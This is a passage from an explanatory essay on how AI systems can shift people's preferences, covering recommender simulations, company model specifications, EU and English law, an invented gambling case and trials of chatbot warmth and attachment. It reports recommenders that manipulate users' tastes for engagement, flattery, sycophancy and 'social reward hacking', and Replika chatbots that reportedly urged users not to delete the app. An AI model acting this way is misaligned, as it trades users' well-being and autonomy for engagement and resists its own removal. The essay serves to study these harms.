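The total also keeps growing for as long as a change lasts. If Priya's interest held at 26 for a seventh week, the total would reach 42 and exceed the limit, even though nothing more had happened to her. A maths tutor whose pupil still loved the subject years later would exceed any limit. Averaging can also hide influence. If an app were equally likely to raise or lower Priya's interest by 15 points, her expected preference would not change, so the measured influence would be zero. The constrained objective would detect this influence because it compares all the possible outcomes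 and their probabilities.

Kanwal and Tran add a limit that concerns the manner of influence. The expected factual error in any belief that shapes a person's preferences must not grow:

E[error at t + 1] ≤ error at t

This would stop a system that knew the facts from converting Bob with false stories, but it would not stop a friend from interesting him in birdwatching. It applies to facts, not moral disagreements. It would do little for Lena, since a prompt to place another bet can influence her without containing anything false.

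### Penalising a simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and all the users started in roughly the same place. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, much as Elster's fox did.

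One recommender that planned ahead to maximise engagement moved users far from their original tastes and left them with similar ones. A short-sighted version had the same effect, but it was weaker. Other recommenders were then trained to maximise the sum of three scores for the content users chose: its value by their current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random.

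| Average total score | Short-sighted, no penalty | Plans ahead, no penalty | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' current tastes (engagement) | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| By their original tastes | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| By their tastes under a random feed | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Sum | 9.7 | 6.3 | 16.1 |

With the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead changed users' preferences much less. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, which the researchers call slight, but few companies would willingly give up that much. The sum rose partly because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise it.

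A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated browsing histories. A penalised recommender trained with this network's predictions did almost as well, scoring 15.5. An auditor relying on the network would have ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worst one was. The network estimated that the unpenalised recommender's content would score 1.3 by users' original tastes, when the true figure was slightly negative.

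The researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting people's tastes, and they assumed they knew how tastes lead to choices. The results show that a penalty can work when there is an incentive to shift tastes, but they don't show how strong that incentive is on any real platform.

### No baseline is neutral

Carroll and colleagues used the random feed to stand in for having no recommender. Ideally, they would have compared users with people who could consider all the available content and direct their own development, but no such people exist. A random feed has its own effects, because if most of the videos on a site are about football, it will show people a lot of football.

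Other baselines are no more neutral. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing proper news as doing nothing, because a site ranked by users' votes might show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For a real user, the alternative to one company's feed may be a rival's feed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a teaching program might be a human tutor. They also accept that comparing people with how they would be if left alone gives bad results for addiction. If Lena asks a chatbot to help her stop gambling, the baseline is Lena gambling every night, and the more the chatbot helps, the more of its budget it uses.

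A baseline that isn't neutral can still be useful. Carroll and colleagues propose using theirs to flag changes that need investigation. Designers could compare a system with several imperfect baselines and look most closely at any change that is large compared with all of them. Somebody would still have to judge the flagged changes, because Lena asked for a large change, while an equally large one in Finley, the jazz fan, needs an explanation.

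### Teachers, therapists and pills

Teaching and therapy exist to change people, and they don't work by argument alone. A pupil may come to love poetry because she admires her teacher. A therapist may treat a fear of spiders, which argument does little to reduce, by having the patient sit near a spider until the fear fades. If every change that bypassed reasoning were illegitimate, both of these changes would be suspect.

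Openness separates these cases from manipulation better than reasoning does. The spider treatment works just as well when the therapist explains it beforehand, and the patient can leave the room, but the dean had to keep his plan from Beth. Openness isn't enough, though, because some methods work on people who know all about them. Most gamblers know that the casino designed its slot machines to keep them playing.

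A drug bypasses reasoning more completely than a teacher or a therapist does. Semaglutide reduces appetite without giving a patient any reason to eat less, but patients who wanted relief from food noise welcomed the effect. A defender of the historical view can say that the patient reasoned earlier, when she learned what the drug does and decided to take it. She can also stop taking it. Ropinirole bypasses reasoning too, but the women who developed compulsions on it say that no one had warned them, and some didn't know for years that they had a reason to stop.

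According to this reply, the legitimacy of a drug-induced change depends much more on what the patient knew and could control than on how the drug acts in the brain. The reply does not fully cover patients who could not have understood the change in advance. Paul argues that people who are about to become parents are in the same position. For such patients, being able to reverse the change matters more than their original consent.

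### What the numbers leave out

No rule based only on scores can both protect Bob and nudge Diana, and defenders of the historical view can cite this as evidence. The changing-reward model includes the change in a person's reward function but not whether the cause was a lie or a walk in the park.

As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change itself as well as its consequences. Bob could give a very low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist through misleading videos, and Diana could give a high score to getting off the couch after a reminder. But Diana dislikes reminders when she is tired, so the designers would still have to decide when to ask her. The most natural choice is when she signed up for a personal trainer, because she knew what trainers do and the trainer had not yet had a chance to influence her.

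### Serving a preference with a bad past

A music app changed Tom's taste without asking him, and he now loves opera and has a season ticket. An assistant that declined to book his seats because of how he came to love opera would be punishing him for something the app did.

The historical view is more convincing about which changes a system may cause than about which preferences others should serve afterwards. If the app changed Tom's tastes by bad means, that is a good reason to give it no credit for his delight, so that its developers don't train it to do the same to other people. The natural-shifts objective does roughly this, because it scores the app by the tastes Tom would otherwise have had. But a separate assistant that had no part in the change can still serve Tom's new tastes by booking the tickets.

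That division works for Tom because opera does him no harm. Lena's craving to bet also came from an app, and even an assistant that had no part in creating it should hesitate before placing her bets. It should hesitate more because she hates the craving and it is costing her money than because of where the craving came from.

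## Setting standards for the assistant's role

Some researchers think AI assistants should follow standards for their role, as pharmacists do. A pharmacist can refuse to sell a customer a fourth packet of sleeping pills without working out which of the customer's preferences are the real ones, because she is following the standards of her job. Those standards give a lot of weight to what customers want, and she usually sells them what they ask for, but their wishes do not settle every case.

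### Preferences as conclusions

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong place to start because people build them out of reasons and values. Someone offered a better-paid job far from her ageing father forms a preference by thinking about the money and what she owes him, rather than by looking up a ranking she already had. She may not arrive at a preference, because money and duty to a parent may have no common scale. She might then be unable to rank the two jobs, which is different from being indifferent between them. A reward function has to give each job a number, which either ranks the jobs or makes them equal, so it cannot represent her inability to rank them.

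If preferences are conclusions people draw from their beliefs and values, an assistant has a reason to examine those beliefs and values. Suppose Alice orders a burger because she now believes her illness is less serious than she thought, though she values her health as much as ever. An assistant that knew this could check the belief with her. If it tracked only her orders, it would mistake her changed belief for a change in taste.

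Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that the theory of rational choice can be used to choose between old and new preferences. Expected utility theory, the standard version, is a test of whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other, and Bob the conspiracy theorist can pass it as easily as the ordinary Bob.

They propose that a system with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, and that a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. This differs from adding up what everybody wants, because people can judge what a role requires separately from what would suit them. A football supporter may want the referee to miss her own team's offside goal without wanting referees in general to ignore the rule.

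In Alice's case, the question becomes what an assistant should do for anyone who has asked it to hold firm. People can discuss that in advance, when they are not hungry. Until they do, "a good assistant" means little, and reasonable people could settle on either answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their paper as a research agenda and do not claim their argument is decisive.

Negotiating these standards still depends on preferences, because the negotiators have preferences about assistants, and AI may have shaped those too. Having to justify a rule to others filters out some of these preferences. For example, a company could hardly defend a rule that let it get people hooked. But people who have grown used to constant flattery might sincerely agree that a good assistant flatters.

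### Judging a relationship by what people need

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) look to psychology for a standard. They focus on people who talk to the same assistant or companion for a long time. The relationship can change both what a person wants and how she sees the AI, so it can affect the target of training and the ratings meant to measure success.

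This allows what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the person's long-term well-being. It can happen without anyone intending it. They count flattery as one example, and cite a report that chatbots on the companion app Replika had tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

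One proposed standard for the assistant's role is Basic Psychological Needs Theory, according to which people need competence, autonomy and relatedness. Each need involves a dilemma within a single person.

Competence is the experience of mastering something. An assistant that drafts every email may leave its user content but gradually less able to write one, so it has to choose between her convenience now and her abilities later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes deliberately make help slightly harder to get.

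Autonomy means making choices that are authentically one's own. This is difficult within a relationship that keeps reshaping a person's preferences, and Kirk and colleagues admit that telling legitimate change from undue influence remains hard in practice.

Relatedness is the sense of belonging with others. An AI companion can relieve loneliness, but someone who has spent months with a partner that never gets tired or cross may find ordinary friends hard work.

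Needs have a clear advantage over preferences because they don't shift every time an app changes someone's tastes. A man who has come to prefer his chatbot to his friends has what he wants, but he may still be isolated. However, needs can conflict. Friction that protects his competence also takes away a choice, and Kirk and colleagues do not rank the needs. Needs are also hard to measure, because psychologists usually ask people how capable or connected they feel, and a flattering AI companion could raise those scores as easily as it raises a star rating.

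### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two developers have written standards for the role. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In practice the two standards agree on a good deal.

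OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look beyond the immediate request. OpenAI asks GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise such a concern, but it may not act on its prediction of what the user would decide as if the user had decided it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

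Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help with learning. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises to train for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though this wording leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial.

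One of OpenAI's red lines is that it will not let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the new version. Anthropic, which goes into more detail about methods, lets Claude try to influence people with evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, a test that the dean who had Beth brainwashed would fail.

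OpenAI and Anthropic both mostly defer to users whose choices are merely unwise. In 2025, OpenAI told its models they could politely push back against a request that ran counter to the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision. Anthropic says that if a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally err on the side of that person's autonomy.

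OpenAI's rules also come close to settling Alice's case. Under the 2025 version, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one from the same person, so she gets her burger. Mowshowitz reports that this ranking of instructions, the "chain of command", is fundamentally unchanged. But a developer's instructions outrank a user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a maths tutor has told the model to give only hints, and it does so even when a pupil demands the full solution. Alice could therefore bind herself by choosing a diet app whose developer had built in the refusal, but not just by asking a general assistant.

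These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

### Manipulation under European law

A company can change its own rules at any time, but not those in the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 of the Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

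One clause bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another forbids exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause such harm.

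The ban covers a system that distorts people's behaviour, whether or not the company intended it to. In its 2025 guidelines on Article 5, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them. Williams and colleagues produced this result in their simulated therapy chats. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, so an advertiser may still appeal openly to people's emotions.

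In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to add a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, but did not change the wording on manipulation.

The law protects people's decisions from harmful interference, which is narrower than protecting their preferences. The app that slipped arias into Tom's playlists changed his taste without asking, but he suffered no significant harm, so Article 5 would not apply. The case of the assistant that soothed Alice is less clear. Her health suffered, but a company could argue that reassurance is neither deceptive nor manipulative, and the outcome would depend on what the assistant told her.

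### Unwise decisions in English law

Judges and doctors in England and Wales often have to decide when someone else may overrule an adult for her own good. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, they must presume that she can decide for herself unless the evidence shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she cannot. They may not treat her as incapable "merely because" her decision is unwise. For example, a man's foolish decision to spend his pension on a racehorse does not by itself let his children take over his bank account.

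A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The disturbance can be temporary, and the Act's code of practice lists the effects of drugs among the possible causes.

Being articulate does not prove that someone can weigh information. The code gives the example of a person with anorexia who understands what will happen if she does not eat but cannot act on that knowledge because her compulsion is too strong. A compulsive gambler might explain the odds perfectly but be unable to take them into account when deciding whether to bet.

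The test applies to one decision at a time, so a court could find that a woman on a dopamine agonist can run her business and choose her medical treatment but cannot, for now, make decisions about gambling.

If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. The Act requires that person to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity. This list includes earlier, present and idealised preferences, and none automatically takes priority.

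### Ruth and the betting account

Ruth, the invented patient whose view of gambling depended on when someone asked her, lives in London and takes ropinirole for restless legs. Her assistant can make payments from her bank account. She asks it, calmly and clearly, to move £20,000 of savings to a betting account. She says that she has enjoyed betting since the spring and can afford to lose the money. She mentioned the ropinirole months ago, when she asked the assistant for advice about sleep.

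| | Requires | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Checking with Ruth if she might not endorse the transfer on reflection | Telling her about the drug, pushing back, then making the transfer | Whether her answer is a final decision if the drug is driving it |
| Anthropic's constitution | Honesty, and weighing her welfare against her autonomy | Warning her, then probably helping, since betting is legal | How much weight her autonomy has if the drug has weakened it |
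| Article 5, if she lived in Dublin | Nothing more of an assistant that carries out her request without manipulating her | Warning her, and either making or declining the transfer | Whether her compulsion is a "disability" that a betting firm's AI may not exploit |
| Mental Capacity Act | That anyone assessing her presume she can decide | An unwise bet | Whether she can weigh the risk against the urge |
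| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A standard that those affected could accept | Whatever that standard allows | What the standard is |
| Kirk and colleagues | Attention to her needs as well as her immediate wishes | Friction, such as suggesting that she wait a day | What to do when protecting her abilities limits her choice |

The assistant should start by telling Ruth plainly that ropinirole can cause compulsive gambling. It should also suggest that she speak to her doctor before changing the dose, since stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal. It can do both without diagnosing her. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes rules under which an AI is a caring adviser, "not a decision-maker", and often asks clarifying questions first. The useful questions here are when the betting started and whether she has tried to stop.

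Suppose Ruth answers that she has read the leaflet, her doctor knows, and she would like the money moved today. OpenAI's rules would then favor making the transfer, and Anthropic's probably would too. The case of the angry email gives little guidance here, because someone who cools down will probably see the email differently, while Ruth is already calm. Ruth's case is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious.

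Under the capacity test, Ruth's answer is good evidence that she understands and remembers the risk, but little evidence of whether she can weigh it. Under the code of practice, repeated decisions that put someone at serious risk, or a decision quite out of character, are a reason to look further. An assistant with a long memory may know that Ruth never used to bet, or that she has twice asked for help to stop. It has no authority under the Act to declare that she lacks capacity, but it can decline to press the button itself without that authority.

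Wrongly complying could also do more harm than wrongly declining. If the assistant declines when Ruth is deciding freely, she can open her bank's app and send the money in a couple of minutes, but if it complies when the drug is causing her choice, she may lose her savings. That is a fair argument for letting an assistant decline to make a large transfer when the signs of compulsion are strong, provided it tells her openly why and does nothing to obstruct her. The argument would weaken if assistants came to control most people's banking, because a refusal would then be much harder to get around.

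Ruth might also have planned for a refusal. In the 2025 Spec, no user could override the rule that models should limit costly or irreversible side effects. OpenAI has since made it a default that users can switch off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also passes on an assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Still, someone with a compulsion might tell her assistant to stop querying her payments, the reverse of Alice's first instruction.

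### The charge of paternalism

A defender of present preferences will object that Ruth, an adult, asked for help with something legal and got a lecture on her medication. The warning is easy to defend, because even Mill thought that a passer-by who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge should warn him if there is time. Mill thought the man should then be free to cross, unless he was a child, delirious, or in a state of excitement or absorption "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A gambling compulsion may well be such a state, so even Mill's principle does not fully settle Ruth's case.

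The better objection is that most patients on an agonist have no impulse control disorder at any given time, so an assistant that became suspicious whenever a patient placed a bet would insult many people who simply like horse racing. The proportion with a disorder is surely higher among patients who move their savings to betting accounts, but nobody has measured it. Under English law, nobody may infer incapacity from a medical condition alone. An assistant could follow the same principle by mentioning the drug's risk once to anyone who might not know about it, and holding back from a payment only when the person's own behaviour gave it reason to.

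An assistant without the standards would not be neutral either. A betting firm designs its app to make depositing money quick and pleasant, so an assistant that did exactly as Ruth asked at every moment would let that design influence what she does with her savings.

### Who writes the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to agree on the standards. So far, the companies write them. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI also collects public comments and says many changes have come from them, but the public has no vote.

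OpenAI argues that having its models follow a chain of command limits its own power, because training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a company imposing its ideals on every request. But OpenAI also decides who ranks where in the chain and which rules a user can switch off, and those decisions could determine whether Ruth's money moves.

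Publishing the rules lets outsiders examine and criticize them. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line and objected to the removal of sections on loving humanity and being curious. Critics cannot do that with a reward function, which the company keeps private. But OpenAI can ignore the objection. Voters can replace the legislatures that passed the AI Act and the Mental Capacity Act, so these laws have a better claim to represent the people they affect. Legislatures are slow, though, and neither law specifies what an assistant should do when Ruth insists.

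A company could get closer to real agreement without waiting for Parliament by asking people who have been in Ruth's position. The women who spoke to the BBC know what a compulsion feels like, and several of them know what might have stopped it. The company could also ask patients who took the same drugs for years without developing a compulsion, and who would resent an assistant that treated them as though they had one.

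## Whether AI changes what people want

Carroll and colleagues kept their example simple by having Bob become a conspiracy theorist in a single step. If real assistants hardly changed what people want, serving present preferences would be much safer than Bob's case suggests, because those preferences would nearly always be ones people would have had anyway. Training experiments can't show whether real assistants change people's preferences, because the users were simulated by language models.

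Records of what people do can't show on their own whether an AI changed what they want. Someone who opens a chatbot every evening may have wanted company all along, or the chatbot may have accustomed her to it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that repeated choice is poor evidence of a fixed, independent preference, because earlier exposure may have shaped it. The paper adds that a change in a user is not automatically a harm, since people often seek advice in order to change. To find out whether the AI caused the change, researchers have to assign people to different AIs at random.

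### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two UK trials, with 3,534 adults in total, that tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as though it were seeking a relationship. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions roughly a month later.

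Everyone used the same open model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers adjusted its warmth with a steering vector. This is a list of numbers, v, which they had trained on thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. They added a multiple of it to the model's internal activity, h, at one layer of the network:

h becomes h + λv

The model joked, spoke of its feelings and claimed to have had experiences when λ was +1, and was formal and impersonal when λ was −1. Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have talked the model out of following them. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, a topic (their own lives or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

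The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points in the first session | Down to 4 points by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference | Steady |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points on average | Rose in all groups, faster with warmth |
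| Feeling connected and understood | 10 points on average | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points at the end | Compared after allowing for answers at the start |

Conversations with the warm chatbot improved people's mood slightly more than conversations with the cold one, but this benefit faded too. After a month, people who had used the warm chatbot did no better than people who had used the cold one on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the trial is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

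### Wanting more, liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results to mean that wanting and liking diverged. They treat ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was as measures of liking, and sadness when the conversations ended and the intention to seek AI company as signs of wanting. They accept that growing attachment and fading novelty can be healthy. A couple may grow closer even as their marriage becomes less exciting. But in a good relationship, people also come to feel better understood and benefit from it. In the trial, participants felt less understood over time, and a month with a warm chatbot did no more for their wellbeing than a month with a cold one.

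The pattern also appeared in individuals. Sadness at parting rose over the month while liking fell for 23 per cent of participants. Both rose for 45 per cent, both fell for 18 per cent, and liking rose without the sadness for 14 per cent. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would increase the share with rising sadness and falling liking by about 4 percentage points, or one person in 23. Most of the people who showed this pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too.

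The case for a split between liking and wanting is weaker than the comparison with addiction suggests. The warm chatbot's engagement rating fell by only 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The cold chatbot's rating rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between them. Even in the last week, people found the warm chatbot more engaging and wanted it more, although liking and wanting were moving in different directions.

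Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can feel sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good, so participants were answering the same question about a bigger loss. The intention to seek AI companionship is a closer measure of wanting. Warmth in a single session made no detectable difference to that intention a month later, which suggests that repeated use matters.

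Both results are self-reported. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

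Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found the warmest version overdone. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose steadily over that period. The typical 2025 model had a λ of about 0.28, nearer to the peak than to either extreme. Developers who train on people's reactions to single conversations would favour warmth, because its advantage is greatest in the first session.

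Warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic on a standard test, so the trial can't show whether people became attached to its warmth or its sycophancy.

### Choosing someone to talk to

A lasting preference for AI company matters more if it replaces a preference for human company. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

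Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Judging by the group sizes, most of this gap came from a change among people assigned to a person. The share of them who preferred AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5, and they found their listener less judgemental than they had expected. Among those assigned to an AI, about 68 per cent had wanted one in the first place, so their preference barely changed.

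Talking to the AI did change people's beliefs about it. They rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had predicted, including those who had asked for a human. Some of them may have wanted a kind listener all along and only learned that the AI could be one.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. The 981 participants in the analysis used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants answered two separate questions, whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, so they could say yes to both.

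| Assigned subject | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal matters | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

This is the best evidence that AI can change people's preferences. People who discussed impersonal matters used the same product for the same month and hardly changed, so neither the passage of time nor familiarity with ChatGPT explains the shift in the others. The shift away from humans is less certain than the shift towards AI, because only the group assigned to personal matters turned away from humans reliably more than the impersonal group did. Nearly three-quarters of the personal group would still choose a person.

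The participants were also unusually willing to talk to ChatGPT. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many dropped out or missed too many daily conversations to be included, and those who disliked talking to ChatGPT were presumably more likely to be among them. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to, and stopped measuring on day 28.

The researchers also looked at which features of the conversations were associated with the shift. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier preference. But the causation may run the other way, since someone who is already warming to a chatbot will confide in it more and give it more feelings to validate.

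### Five days of relationship advice

In the UK trials, a chatbot's memory of its users made little difference to most outcomes, although many people expect it to increase the chatbot's influence. Memory was the main subject of *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days in a row asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version had no information about them, another remembered the previous days' conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

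Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate whichever version they had. By the end, they were also more willing to say that it was acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, or to tell it intimate things. Personalisation did not speed up this change, and on the first day people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous.

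Participants also said how comfortable they were asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This comfort fell in the group whose chatbot had no information about them and in the group whose chatbot remembered their conversations, but not in the group whose chatbot had their questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user feels more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend, but this is a guess that the study was not designed to test.

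Everyone in this study talked to a chatbot about relationships, so the daily changes may not be due to the chatbot alone. Answering the same questions five days in a row, or spending an hour and a half in a week thinking about their relationships, might have had some of the same effects. The study measured participants' beliefs about the chatbot, attachment to it and stated attitudes, with the last measurements taken on the fifth day.

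### A year later

Only one of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether such changes last. In 2024, researchers asked 89 people to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for things like coping with stress and talking through personal struggles. Another 60 carried on as usual. The first group reported more attachment to the AI, but neither group reported becoming more dependent on it.

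For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. They found no reliable difference between the groups in attitudes to AI, dependence, loneliness, or use of AI for company or escape. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale for compulsive use. People's reasons for using AI were fairly stable, and those who had wanted company or escape at the end of the experiment reported more problematic use a year later.

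This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that what people bring to a chatbot matters more in the long run than five weeks of assigned use. But the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference, and people in the comparison group could also use AI. Suh and colleagues did not compare attachment itself. People who had dropped out tended to be younger and more impulsive, and more of them had reported a mental health condition, so the survey may have missed those most at risk.

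### Values that moved for a few minutes

An AI that changed how much people cared about success or family would affect far more of their decisions than one that only made them attached to it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for such a change in 200 American adults, who advised strangers on three real dilemmas. In one, a person has to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where a partner is happy.

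Participants wrote advice on the first dilemma without help. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and never to recommend anything. Participants then wrote advice on the third dilemma alone. After each dilemma, they rated from 1 to 6 how much various descriptions of a person resembled them.

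The researchers sorted these ratings into four groups of values and adjusted them for each person's tendency to give high or low scores. They then calculated

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × concern for others) / 10

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, and conservation covers values such as tradition and security. The multipliers are the numbers of questions in each group. A score above zero means someone gives more weight to personal interests than to social ones.

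All four groups began slightly below zero. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups moved above zero, rising 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the group that had only read the summary. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which took about six minutes.

The shift came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants reported caring about others nearly as much as before. The conversations also gave participants a few more minutes to think, which may have caused the shift instead of anything the chatbots said. How much participants liked the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted, so a company could not have detected the effect from satisfaction ratings.

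A change that disappears in minutes looks more like a mood than a new set of values. It could still matter if someone makes a lasting decision in the meantime. A woman who accepts a job in another city while her career feels more important than usual has to live there after the feeling passes.

Some other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite two examples, both involving an AI that was arguing for something. In one experiment, a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while a neutral chatbot had no effect. In other work, long conversations with an AI led to a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories, the reverse of what happened to Bob.

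When a chatbot hasn't been told to persuade, the changes in people that build up over days or weeks mostly concern AI itself, specifically how close they feel to it and how willing they are to confide in it. Serving people's present preferences is therefore safer when those preferences aren't about AI. There is little reason to think Alice's assistant made her want the burger she asks for. But when a lonely man asks his AI companion for another hour of conversation every night, the first explanation to consider is that the companion made him want it.

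Nor do small effects remove the incentive to influence people, since Carroll and colleagues' theorem requires only a small lasting gain.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in trials talk to chatbots on a schedule and know that researchers are watching. Ordinary conversations may be longer and happen at worse moments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, another copy of Claude classified the conversations and the researchers read only summaries.

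The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It defined values as deep principles rather than passing preferences. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about which species live there, press her to rank jobs above nature when she doesn't really rank them that way, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

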